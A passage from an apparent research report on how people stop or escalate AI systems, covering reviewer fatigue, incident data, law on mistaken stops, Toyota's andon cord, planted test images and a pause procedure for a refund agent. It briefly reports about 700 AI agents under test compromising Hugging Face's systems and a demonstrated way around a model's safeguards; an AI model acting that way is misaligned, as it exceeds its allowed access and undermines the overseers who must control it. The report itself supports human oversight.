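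Escalating fewer actions helps only because the guard can partly distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. The formula implies that about 59% of the dangerous actions would pass if the guard escalated 80 actions at random, compared with about 52% if it escalated all 125 in random order. Leaving out an action that is probably safe improves safety because the reviewer then reaches the dangerous ones while less tired.

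Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it in people. The result depends entirely on that assumption, because a reviewer who never tired would catch everything, and the guard should escalate every action. The reviewer in the model also never gets a break, whereas five people who each reviewed 25 actions would catch all 83 dangerous ones.

Real reviewers may start out catching far fewer dangerous actions than the model's reviewer, who begins at 100%. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. Their performance did decline, but the test didn't vary how many actions they had to review. Neither study therefore shows that escalating more actions to real reviewers makes a system less safe.

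The model also needs a correct label for each action, which may not exist. Turan had an AI model judge all 125 actions in three roles. It labelled 45 actions safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role. If human reviewers differ anywhere near as much, they will often disagree about whether a stop was justified.

### Incidents in which nobody stopped the system

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents under fixed rules, recording what had stopped the system, if anything, and what could have stopped it. Perez resolved the models' disagreements with a procedure set in advance, deciding some cases personally, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the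 harm.

Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 972 (80%) involved no stop. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped the system. Companies or other private organisations made 76 of these stops, government bodies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34. The other 32 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system.

Perez also asked whether stopping the system had been an option in the cases where it wasn't stopped. The table shows the results, calculated from the published totals for each type of system. An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, so this category includes self-driving cars and robots as well as software agents. An assistive system helps a person make decisions.

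| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Stop possible but missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 35 |
| Assistive | 210 | 48 | 103 | 59 |
| Other | 883 | 155 | 190 | 538 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 632 |

A stop was possible but missing in 632 cases. In 506 of them, somebody lacked the legal or institutional authority to make or order it, and in the other 126 the technology did not exist. Agentic systems showed the reverse pattern, with 30 technical gaps and five legal ones. The overall balance depends heavily on Perez's decision to count harms from content such as deepfakes as legal gaps, on the grounds that these cases mainly lacked a legal duty and a remedy.

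The cases where a stop was available but unused are the most relevant to people's willingness to step in. They make up 35% of all incidents without a stop and 57% of the agentic ones. A stop counts as available if somebody could have pressed a switch or used a legal power, even if that person didn't know anything was wrong or had no time to react. The higher share for agentic incidents therefore may not mean that people are especially reluctant to stop agents.

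The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. They agreed even less often on how autonomous a system was. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and found that five needed changing.

Even the definition of a stop is hard to apply consistently. Perez's rules exclude withdrawals after the harm is complete, so a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots days after one ran into a child doesn't count. Uber's suspension of testing after the fatal crash in Tempe does count, although it also came after the harm.

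The 80% figure covers only faults that caused harm, so it doesn't measure how often people fail to stop faulty AI. Suppose 10,000 systems develop faults, and overseers stop 9,000 of them before any harm occurs. The other 1,000 cause harm and enter the database, and somebody stops 200 of those. The database would show no stop in 80% of incidents, although people failed to stop only 800 of the 10,000 faulty systems, or 8%. If overseers had stopped none of the 10,000 early and somebody had later stopped 2,000, the database would still show 80%, but people would have failed to stop 8,000 systems.

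Perez acknowledges that a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to be recorded. The database includes some near harms but doesn't label them, so we can't use them to correct the figure. A catalogue of harms also can't show how often people stopped a system needlessly.

### Do targets for AI use discourage stops?

Some employers have given staff a reason to keep agents running. According to the Financial Times report on the AWS outage, Amazon set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and tracked adoption closely. A developer could still meet that target while stopping an agent many times a week.

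Rankings by volume could create more pressure. A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by how many tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, they used (Fortune, 2026). Some workers ran agents for hours to raise their totals, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026). Amazon told its staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several employees feared that managers were watching it. Both companies dropped their internal tracking after staff gave agents useless tasks, Fortune (2026) reported in July.

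People who run an agent for no good reason are not necessarily reluctant to stop one that is doing damage. Counting tokens could reward some stops, because an agent uses more tokens when it has to redo a rejected step, but shutting the agent down altogether would lower the total.

DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* comes closest to linking usage targets to weaker oversight. It warns that developers with an incentive to maximise output could become more willing to accept poor AI-generated code without rigorous review, but this is a plausible prediction rather than a finding. An Amazon developer also told The Guardian that pressure to use AI had led to worse code, though that could have happened without anyone hesitating to halt an agent.

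There seems to be no published evidence on whether targets for AI use make staff less willing to stop agents. If Meta and Amazon kept the logs, they may be able to find out by comparing how often staff rejected commands or interrupted agents on similar kinds of work before and after the tracking ended.

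## How does the law treat a stop that turns out to be mistaken?

Hardly any law deals specifically with an employee who stops an AI system by mistake, so the consequences depend mostly on the employer and on general employment law. Lawmakers have dealt with needless stops for much longer on trains and escalators and in refineries. British courts, for example, can fine a train passenger who sets off the emergency alarm without a good reason.

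### Fines for pulling the alarm

In 1933, alarm handles on British trains carried the notice "PENALTY £5 for improper use", according to Perez. London's railway byelaws still make it an offence to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause".

That wording allows for honest mistakes. A passenger who smells burning and pulls the alarm has a reasonable cause, even if the smell proves harmless. A court that applied the test properly would judge the passenger by what they knew at the time, which should limit outcome bias. The byelaw on escalators is stricter because it forbids stopping one except "in an emergency". Read literally, it could apply to someone who sincerely mistook a harmless stumble for an emergency, though a prosecution seems unlikely.

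Deliberate misuse of alarms delays trains. Passengers of Greater Anglia, a train company in eastern England, set off alarms without reason 219 times in 2018, causing about 4,100 minutes of delay, or 19 minutes per alarm, according to the Gazette (2019). The company threatened to prosecute offenders, who could face a fine of up to £1,000.

Holden (2019), in *Warning from Greater Anglia about emergency cord pulling*, calls all 219 activations malicious. But Greater Anglia's head of safety told the Gazette that people had recently used the alarm because they had fallen asleep, which is selfish but hardly malicious. The East Anglian Daily Times reported that the company counted another 89 activations between April 1 and September 4, 2021, 13% of them by customers who wanted help. These figures don't show whether the threat of a fine prevents pranks, or whether it also makes passengers hesitate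 when they are unsure if a stranger is ill.

Engineers have made needless alarms less disruptive. On current carriages, Perez explains, the alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can stop there or continue to the next platform, where passengers can get off safely. But passengers may think nobody has heard them. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a carriage. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen climbed out onto the track.

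### Buttons that anyone can press

An escalator's emergency button stops it immediately, which can make riders fall. Washington's transit authority therefore avoided publicising its buttons, fearing that pranksters would press them. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Keeping the buttons obscure may have prevented some needless stops, but it made justified ones less likely.

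Signs do not guarantee that people will act. On February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the machinery. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about twelve people walked past before somebody called 911, roughly 18 minutes after he fell. Perez reports that two riders pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked button until a transit employee did. He died ten days later.

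Nothing in these accounts suggests that the passers-by feared a penalty. Some may not have realised that he was in danger. The two who pulled at him evidently saw that he needed help, but they may not have noticed the button or known that they could use it. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports that the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, afterwards stressed that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency. The MBTA also began a campaign to remind riders about the buttons.

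In June, an escalator in nearby Cambridge caught a person's loose clothing. Passers-by pressed the emergency stop and the person was unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). On July 31, the escalator at Davis station trapped a second rider. The person ahead pressed the button, and the rider escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH (2026). The MBTA praised the person who stopped the escalator, according to Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026).

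The campaign may have helped, but the heavy news coverage of McCluskey's death may have too. The person who acted in July was also standing directly in front of the victim, which made the danger harder to overlook.

If somebody needlessly presses an escalator's stop button and a rider falls, the rider may have nobody to sue, because anyone could have pressed it and the person who did may be gone. Perez cites *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.* (1997), in which a Maryland court declined to presume that the escalator's operator had been negligent. A button that anyone can press therefore protects people who make honest mistakes, but also pranksters, because both are hard to identify.

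### Refusing dangerous work

A refinery holds hot, pressurised and reactive materials, and an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent. US federal rules therefore assign emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators".

Other workers have a narrower right. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court recognised that employees may refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. Because the test is reasonable belief, the right can protect a worker who turns out to be wrong. But it only lets workers keep themselves out of grave danger, and doesn't give them authority to shut down the machine. A warehouse worker could rely on it to avoid working beside a robot that seemed out of control, but it would not protect a clerk who halted a benefits algorithm because its decisions looked unfair.

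California went further after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Since October 2017, the state's refineries have had to let any employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard. They must also authorize the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one.

A right to recommend a stop separates noticing a danger from deciding what to do about it, which makes sense when a badly managed shutdown could be dangerous. Such a right might have helped on the bullet train Nozomi 34, where maintenance workers and dispatchers each left the decision to the other, but it only works if someone listens to the recommendation.

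A refinery would find it awkward to punish an employee for using authority that the state required it to grant. But the authority to recommend a shutdown doesn't guarantee that the employee will face no consequences if the shutdown proves unnecessary. BP did promise its workers that kind of protection, and the Deepwater Horizon crew still continued working.

### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

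Under Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must design the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must then halt "in a safe state", which the Act doesn't define.

Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to suspend use if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the relevant authority without undue delay.

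Neither duty applies yet, because the EU has delayed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

Article 26(5) sets a fairly low threshold, "reason to consider". Suppose a hospital suspends a diagnostic tool because it seems to be missing tumours in younger patients, and the pattern turns out to be chance. The hospital has done what the article requires, so it has a good answer to complaints about the lost time. But the duty falls on the hospital, and the article leaves open whether a radiologist may suspend the tool without asking a manager, and whether the hospital may discipline one who does so needlessly.

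Perez criticises the Act for leaving the same questions open about the stop button: who may order a halt, what evidence they need, and what follows if they were wrong. The Act's preamble does describe overseers deciding whether, when and how to intervene, but a preamble, unlike an article, does not create duties. Deployers may also struggle to find good evidence, because the provider writes the instructions and deployers usually can't inspect the underlying model. Even careful deployers will therefore suspend some systems needlessly.

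Legislators have a reasonable case for leaving open how much evidence an overseer needs before stopping a system. The harm from a missed or needless stop differs greatly between a factory robot and a program that ranks job applicants, so a single threshold would suit neither. But legislators could still protect overseers who stop a system on reasonable grounds without setting a threshold for every system.

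### Seven out of forty

Perez examined forty laws, standards and policies on AI from governments, international bodies and companies. Only seven contain a binding requirement or power to stop, and only three of those apply to an AI system in operation. The other four cover matters such as suspending a service or revoking a licence.

| Law | Who can or must act | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The overseer can interrupt the system | Not specified |
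| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer must suspend its use | It has reason to consider that use as instructed may present a risk |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown | Necessary to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system; agencies can require suspension or recall | A serious incident |

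In South Korea, a company that receives a shutdown request must comply unless it has "good cause" to refuse. That gives it some protection against an official's mistake, but arguing over what counts as good cause could waste time in an emergency. Perez found that the AI laws generally leave liability for a wrongful stop unresolved.

The count of seven out of 40 slightly understates what the law provides. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots that address similar problems, and treating them as one would make the count seven out of 28. Several others are voluntary standards or company policies, which wouldn't be expected to contain a binding legal duty. Perez also left out laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and some of these provide for stops. In Texas, for example, the authorities must suspend, restrict or withdraw an automated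 vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle isn't safe to operate.

### Protection for reporting a danger

California and Connecticut forbid developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers. According to Perez, the protection covers employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. New York's frontier model law has no such protection of its own. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the AI Act.

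These laws protect people who report a danger, but none of the protections Perez describes covers an employee who stops a system by mistake. Suppose an engineer at an AI company halts a training run that seems dangerous and immediately tells a superior, and the apparent danger turns out to be a faulty sensor reading. Even if the law protected the report, the company could argue that it was disciplining the engineer for halting the run.

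An employee who wants legal protection therefore has a reason to report the problem and leave the system running. That may be sensible if a superior can respond quickly, but it helps little if the harm will happen within minutes.

Most overseers fall outside the state laws, which cover people who work on safety at frontier developers. If a nurse mistakenly overrides an alert, or an insurer's case manager mistakenly departs from a prediction, they would have to rely for protection on general employment law, their contract or a no-blame rule at work.

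### When a government orders the stop

Governments can order much larger stops than any overseer can make, and companies can challenge them in court. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the order, objecting that the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The judge found the department in contempt of court, but an appeals court reversed the finding. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and deepwater permits fell by about 71%, according to research that Perez cites. A court can cancel a stop it considers unjustified, but by then much of the cost may be impossible to recover.

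Regulators may also act before they know the cause of a danger. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash. The agency let the planes fly again only after fixes it specified, including a software change. If the investigation had cleared the aircraft, the grounding would have been unnecessary in hindsight but still a reasonable response to two crashes.

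The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 is harder to judge. The US government did not publish its order, so the public account comes largely from Anthropic, which had to comply.

Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. According to Perez, the government justified the order by citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards, but it disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it done through a transparent process set out in law.

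Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the method, and the government checked it. Access then returned in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide return on July 1.

The new filter shows that there was a weakness to fix, which Anthropic had not denied, but it doesn't show whether the weakness justified withdrawing both models. If other public models could do the same things, the withdrawal may have prevented very little. It may have been justified if the government had evidence of a more serious danger, but outsiders haven't seen any such evidence and can't check it. The order was aimed only at foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access, which did nothing to reduce the danger the government had in mind.

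The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a defined type of incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have to decide within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The order would remain in force during the reconsideration, so a company could lose about a week of business before the government withdrew a mistaken order.

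## How can a stop and escalation procedure keep people willing to use it?

Few laws protect an overseer who stops an AI system by mistake, so overseers' willingness to stop one depends largely on their employer's procedure. Carmakers have used such procedures for decades. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who notices a problem can pull a cord to call for help, and the line halts if nobody solves the problem in time.

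### What happens when a worker pulls the cord

The cord is part of a system called andon, after a Japanese word for a lantern. At Toyota's Burnaston factory in England, the cord runs the length of the line. According to Toyota UK, pulling it lights up the worker's station number on a board, so the team leader knows where to go. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) explains that Toyota has also used buttons, switches and automatic sensors.

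The line can halt only when it reaches the next "fixed position", the point at which one complete job ends. According to Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), Toyota delays the halt to give the supervisor time to solve the problem and to ensure that, if the line does halt, all the stations are at the same stage of their work.

NUMMI, a California factory that General Motors and Toyota opened together in 1984, used the same system. Adler (1992), in *The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’*, quotes a manager there who said that pulling the cord would stop the line unless somebody pulled it again before the next car was due to enter the team's workspace. The second pull kept the line moving if the team leader solved the problem quickly, but the line stopped if nobody came. The bullet train Nozomi 34, by contrast, kept running while the dispatchers and maintenance workers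 waited for each other.

In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Change a Culture*, a former Toyota employee who helped train NUMMI's staff describes the system as a promise from managers that whenever a worker had a problem, the team leader would come within the worker's job cycle, about a minute. When colleagues from General Motors asked whether Toyota really intended to give these workers the right to stop the line, Toyota replied that it intended to give them the obligation to do so.

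The same writer saw a different arrangement at a factory near Detroit in 1995. A worker attached the wrong part to a car and noticed only after the car had moved on. The nearest stop button was about 30 paces away, and pressing it would have immediately shut down the entire line and brought a supervisor. The worker did nothing. We don't know his reasons, but a button within reach that stopped less of the line would have been much easier to use.

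### Counting the pulls

Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while those at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. Schifferes (2007), in *The triumph of lean production*, attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. The figures aren't adjusted for how many vehicles each plant built, but a difference in output could hardly explain a thousandfold gap.

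Gemba Academy, a training company, gives a much higher figure for Toyota's Kentucky plant. Citing the plant's virtual tour, it reports 5,000 pulls a day, or two and a half per vehicle at 2,000 vehicles a day. Schifferes's figure works out to about 400 pulls a day in a five-day week. The counts may come from different years or cover different kinds of call, since workers also pull the cord when they run short of parts. Neither count shows how often the line stopped.

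The NUMMI manager estimated 100 pulls a day on the final assembly line and 30 minutes of stoppage per shift. He treated a gradual fall in both numbers as a sign of better quality. Pulls would also fall if workers became reluctant to stop the line, and one team leader described such pressure to Adler. He said group leaders had begun to rush over and pull the cord again to restart the line, sometimes without asking what was wrong. He guessed that senior managers were pressing them about downtime. Adler's later interviews suggest the problem was temporary.

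### Copying the cord without the response

Ford had tried to copy Toyota's response to cord pulls as well as the cord itself. The company worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the Dearborn plant opened, and it created team leaders to answer the calls. According to Lean Blog's *Did Ford’s Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026), Ford's finance staff then compared the plant with a sister plant that had similar output and quality without team leaders, and Ford got rid of the role.

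If the comparison was fair, Ford may have saved money without making its trucks worse. But the figures might have left out defects that appeared later, and the story is second-hand. The consultant who wrote the blog admits almost all the Ford practitioners he had contacted left the company between 2003 and 2008.

Calls for help can also go unanswered because team leaders are too busy. In a 2019 review, a worker at Hino, a truckmaker that belonged to Toyota's group, said that team leaders were usually filling in for missing staff and were "not really available to lead their team". Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) quotes this among a small, unsystematic set of workers' reviews, so it can't show how common the problem is. The same article argues that many people go quiet because they spoke up before and nothing happened. They need someone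 who has time to answer and who tells them afterwards what came of the call, which a no-blame rule doesn't provide.

### Planted faults

Car workers find problems every day, but someone overseeing an AI system may rarely see a serious fault, and people easily overlook rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. In real airport and cancer screening, targets appear in well under 1% of cases, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that even trained radiologists and American airport screeners show the same effect.

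Many airports therefore use a system called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of about 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the X-ray image again with the picture removed.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners, who caught 79% of them. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item, so the planted-image scores are useful. But screeners scored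 higher on the planted images than in the covert tests, so the planted-image scores probably overstate how many real threats a screener would catch.

One person's score also takes a long time to become trustworthy. Its reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences between them, with luck accounting for the rest. The airport's results fit a simple formula, in which n is the number of planted images each screener has seen:

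reliability ≈ n / (n + 54)

After 20 images, the reliability of a screener's score is 0.27, so nearly three quarters of the variation is luck. Reliability reaches 0.7 after about 125 images, 0.8 after 214 and 0.9 after 481. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener.

It is less clear that planted threats make people more alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments that tested seven possible remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more rare targets, and false alarms rose too. This suggests that people began reporting targets on less evidence, which would still be an improvement where overseers wait too long. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases was no more sensitive than double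 screening.

A planted fault must also look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one planted image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimated that removing the badly aligned images would have raised the miss rate only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

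More seriously, the airport's data didn't include false alarms, so a screener who rejected every bag would have got a perfect score.

### A procedure for a refund agent

The andon cord has spread from factories to customer service. Jeff Bezos used the term in Amazon's 2012 letter to shareholders, according to Shmula's *Customer Service Andon Cord*.

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that reads customers' complaints and pays refunds. The agent handles most cases alone and sends doubtful ones to six overseers, who approve or reject them. The overseers also watch for odd patterns, such as a sudden rise in refunds for one product. A single bad refund costs little, but if customers discover wording that always gets them a refund, the shop could lose thousands of dollars.

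The table lists the parts of a procedure and the kind of evidence behind each. "Reasoned" means the rule follows from a model or an individual case, with no test here to support it.

| Element | Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Any overseer can suspend the agent's payments | Tested only elsewhere: emergency calls rose in the MERIT hospital trial, as part of a larger package |
| Decision on shutdown | A named duty manager decides within 15 minutes, and payments stay off until then | Reasoned from the volunteer's dilemma and Nozomi 34 |
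| Automatic halts | Payments stop at thresholds that managers set in advance | Tested with AI for blocking single commands; reasoned for halting a whole agent |
| Alert limit | Each overseer reviews at most 40 doubtful refunds per shift | Reasoned from Turan's model of tired reviewers |
| Escalation questions | The wording is neutral, and "I can't tell" is a reason to pause | Reasoned from Nozomi 34 and the threshold formula |
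| Restart | The agent returns in stages after a fixed list of checks | Reasoned, with the return of Claude Fable 5 as a precedent |
| No-blame rule | It covers honest pauses and honest decisions to continue | Reasoned from the threshold formula |
| Planted cases | 3% of alerts are fake frauds, and another 3% are fake but honest claims | Tested with AI as a measure of misses; tested only elsewhere as a way to keep people alert |
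| Review of decisions | The reviewer doesn't know how the case turned out | Tested only elsewhere, in experiments on outcome bias |
| Expected needless pauses | Managers calculate the number each quarter | Reasoned from the threshold formula |

**The pause.** The button should withdraw the agent's permission to make payments, because Perez warns that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. Any payment in progress should first finish or cancel, much as Toyota's line keeps running to the end of a job. The pause delays customers' refunds, but the shop can pay them later, whereas it may never recover a refund it should not have paid. Staff can pay urgent refunds by hand.

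Overseers shouldn't need to know what caused a problem before they pause an agent. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents under test at OpenAI compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

The overseer writes one sentence about what they saw, and the duty manager does the rest of the paperwork. In the earlier example, having to fill out a form after every override was enough to raise the threshold to 33%.

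Gaube and colleagues want organisations to assign oversight explicitly, so the rota names one duty manager for each shift. The manager can restart the agent, keep it paused while staff investigate, or shut it down. If the manager doesn't answer within 15 minutes, a named deputy decides, and payments stay off in the meantime. Neither should have a target for how quickly customers get refunds. Both also need enough free time to answer, which the team leaders at Hino lacked. By the next day, the manager tells the overseer what the investigation found.

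Payments stop automatically if the agent refunds a customer more than they spent, if the hourly total is far above normal, or if more than a day's worth of alerts is waiting. Managers set these limits in advance so that nobody has to argue about them while customers are complaining. Managers can't raise a limit during a halt.

Alerts beyond the limit of 40 wait for the next shift, and the agent doesn't pay those refunds in the meantime. Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, but their results don't show where to set the limit, so 40 is only a starting point. The shop could randomly assign shifts a limit of 20, 40 or 60 and compare how many planted frauds the overseers catch. It could also shorten the queue by sending overseers fewer alerts, but the recovery-room trial showed that this can let real problems last longer.

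A duty manager who asks "Is there any reason we can't carry on?" makes it awkward to say yes. A better question is "What have you seen, and how likely is it that the agent is making bad payments?" The overseer can answer "less than 2%", "2% or more" or "I can't tell". The agent stays paused after either of the last two, because someone who can't tell isn't 98% sure that everything is fine. The manager can also ask what evidence would change the overseer's mind, a question that Mitchell and colleagues suggest for high-stakes moments.

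None of the forty laws, standards and policies that Perez examined fully explains what an organisation must preserve after a stop, or when the system may run again. The shop should therefore copy the agent's logs before anyone changes anything. If staff find a fault, they correct it and rerun the cases that went wrong. The agent then handles small refunds, with a person checking each one, before it returns to normal. If an hour of standard checks finds nothing, the agent goes through the same stages. Finding nothing has to be an acceptable reason to restart. Otherwise, every needless pause would become a long one, and overseers would hesitate to pause the agent.

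### How many needless pauses to expect

Suppose a needless pause costs the shop $500 in staff time and annoyed customers, and a fault costs $24,500 if nobody pauses the agent. By the threshold formula, an overseer should pause the agent when the probability of a fault is above 500 / 25,000, or 2%.

In three months, the overseers notice 500 unusual patterns, ten of which come from real faults. The odds of a fault are therefore 1 to 49 before anyone looks more closely. A miss is 49 times as bad as a needless pause, which cancels out those odds, so the overseers should pause whenever the evidence is more likely under a fault than under normal operation.

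How often this happens when nothing is wrong depends on their sensitivity, d′.

| d′ | Faults caught, out of 10 | Needless pauses | Cost of misses and needless pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 151 | $151,000 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 78 | $78,000 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 33 | $33,000 |

Without any pauses, the ten faults would cost $245,000. With a d′ of 2, the shop should expect about 78 needless pauses a quarter, or one per overseer per week. Even if all six overseers were equally good and saw the same number of patterns, each overseer's quarterly total would often fall anywhere between 7 and 19 by chance.

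A very low number of needless pauses is more worrying. If the overseers waited to pause until a fault seemed 50% likely, they would make about one needless pause a quarter between them, but they would catch fewer than two of the ten faults. The shop would lose about $203,000.

The shop won't know d′ at first, but it can make a second estimate from the overseers' own judgements. Each time they pause the agent, they record how likely a fault seems. If an overseer makes ten pauses at 5%, five at 20% and one at 60%, the expected number of needless ones is:

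10 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.80 + 1 × 0.40 = 13.9

Even if the overseer's estimates are exactly right, there is about an 8% chance that all 16 will prove needless, so one such run is weak evidence of poor judgement. If it happened quarter after quarter, the overseer would probably be overestimating the danger, and a manager could show them the figures.

### Judging the overseers

A fair review covers decisions to continue as well as pauses. Each quarter, a reviewer from another department who has no refund target examines 40 of each. The reviewer sees the same information the overseer had at the time and never learns how the case turned out. Before learning what the overseer did, the reviewer writes down whether they would have paused the agent and how likely a fault seemed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar step for people who work with AI agents, so that they form their own view before seeing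 the agent's.

The file should also state what share of pauses the shop expects to be unnecessary. Similar information about an AI's errors made mock jurors clearly more forgiving in one of the two radiology cases. If the reviewer and overseer disagree, a second reviewer examines the case. If reasonable people still disagree, the overseer has done nothing wrong.

This review can show whether overseers reason well, but reviewers will rarely find a real miss. With a d′ of 2, the overseers decide to continue about 414 times a quarter, and fewer than two of those decisions are misses. A random sample of 40 would include a miss about once every six or seven quarters.

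Planted cases fill part of this gap. If 3% of an overseer's 40 daily alerts are fake frauds, the overseer sees 1.2 per shift on average, and six overseers together see about 200 in 28 working days, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about six percentage points. The shop loses no money if an overseer approves a fake fraud, and overseers learn immediately whether they were right.

Measuring one person reliably takes much longer. If the airport's figures applied here, an overseer would need 214 fake frauds for a reliability of 0.8, which would take about 178 shifts. The real number could be higher or lower, depending on how much the overseers differ from one another. The shop should therefore be careful about drawing conclusions from one person's score in the first year.

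The fake but honest claims are meant to reveal overseers who reject too much. With both figures, the shop can calculate the overseers' d′ for doubtful refunds. Their d′ for patterns across many refunds may be different, and to measure it the shop would have to run drills with simulated faults.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving overseers a break, a change of task or retraining when they miss test cases. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, but some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores, according to Buser and colleagues. Penalties would be a mistake for the refund team, since they would give overseers a reason to look for test cases instead of real fraud.

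### Could people abuse a no-blame rule?

If needless pauses have no consequences, some overseers may read less carefully and pause the agent at the first sign of anything unusual. Others might pause it out of spite or to reduce their workload. The earlier model supports this worry, because an overseer who fears blame for misses but not for needless stops should stop everything.

The rule therefore has to cover honest misses too. If overseers aren't blamed for false alarms or honest misses, they have no personal reason to depart from the shop's 2% threshold. This still depends on overseers caring about doing the job well. One who doesn't care may stop looking, but planted cases should reveal that.

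The rule protects an overseer who pauses the agent if they can describe what they saw and why it worried them, even if they were wrong. Inventing a reason or pausing the agent to annoy a manager isn't protected. Toyota also blamed individuals in some cases. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, NUMMI's trainees admired how its Japanese staff looked for causes without blaming anyone, but trainers there openly called out individuals who kept repeating the same mistake.

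A limit on the number of pauses would cause the same trouble as a target for overrides, because it would restrict overseers most when the agent was failing. Instead, after an overseer's third pause in a shift, a colleague could examine the evidence while the agent stays paused. Each malicious pause would still cost about $500, so 49 of them would do as much damage as one missed fault.

### False warnings from automatic halts

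The hourly limit on refunds will sometimes stop the agent when nothing is wrong. If normal hourly totals follow a bell curve, the shop should expect about 12 false halts over the 8,760 hours in a year with the limit set three standard deviations above the average, and about 199 with it set at two.

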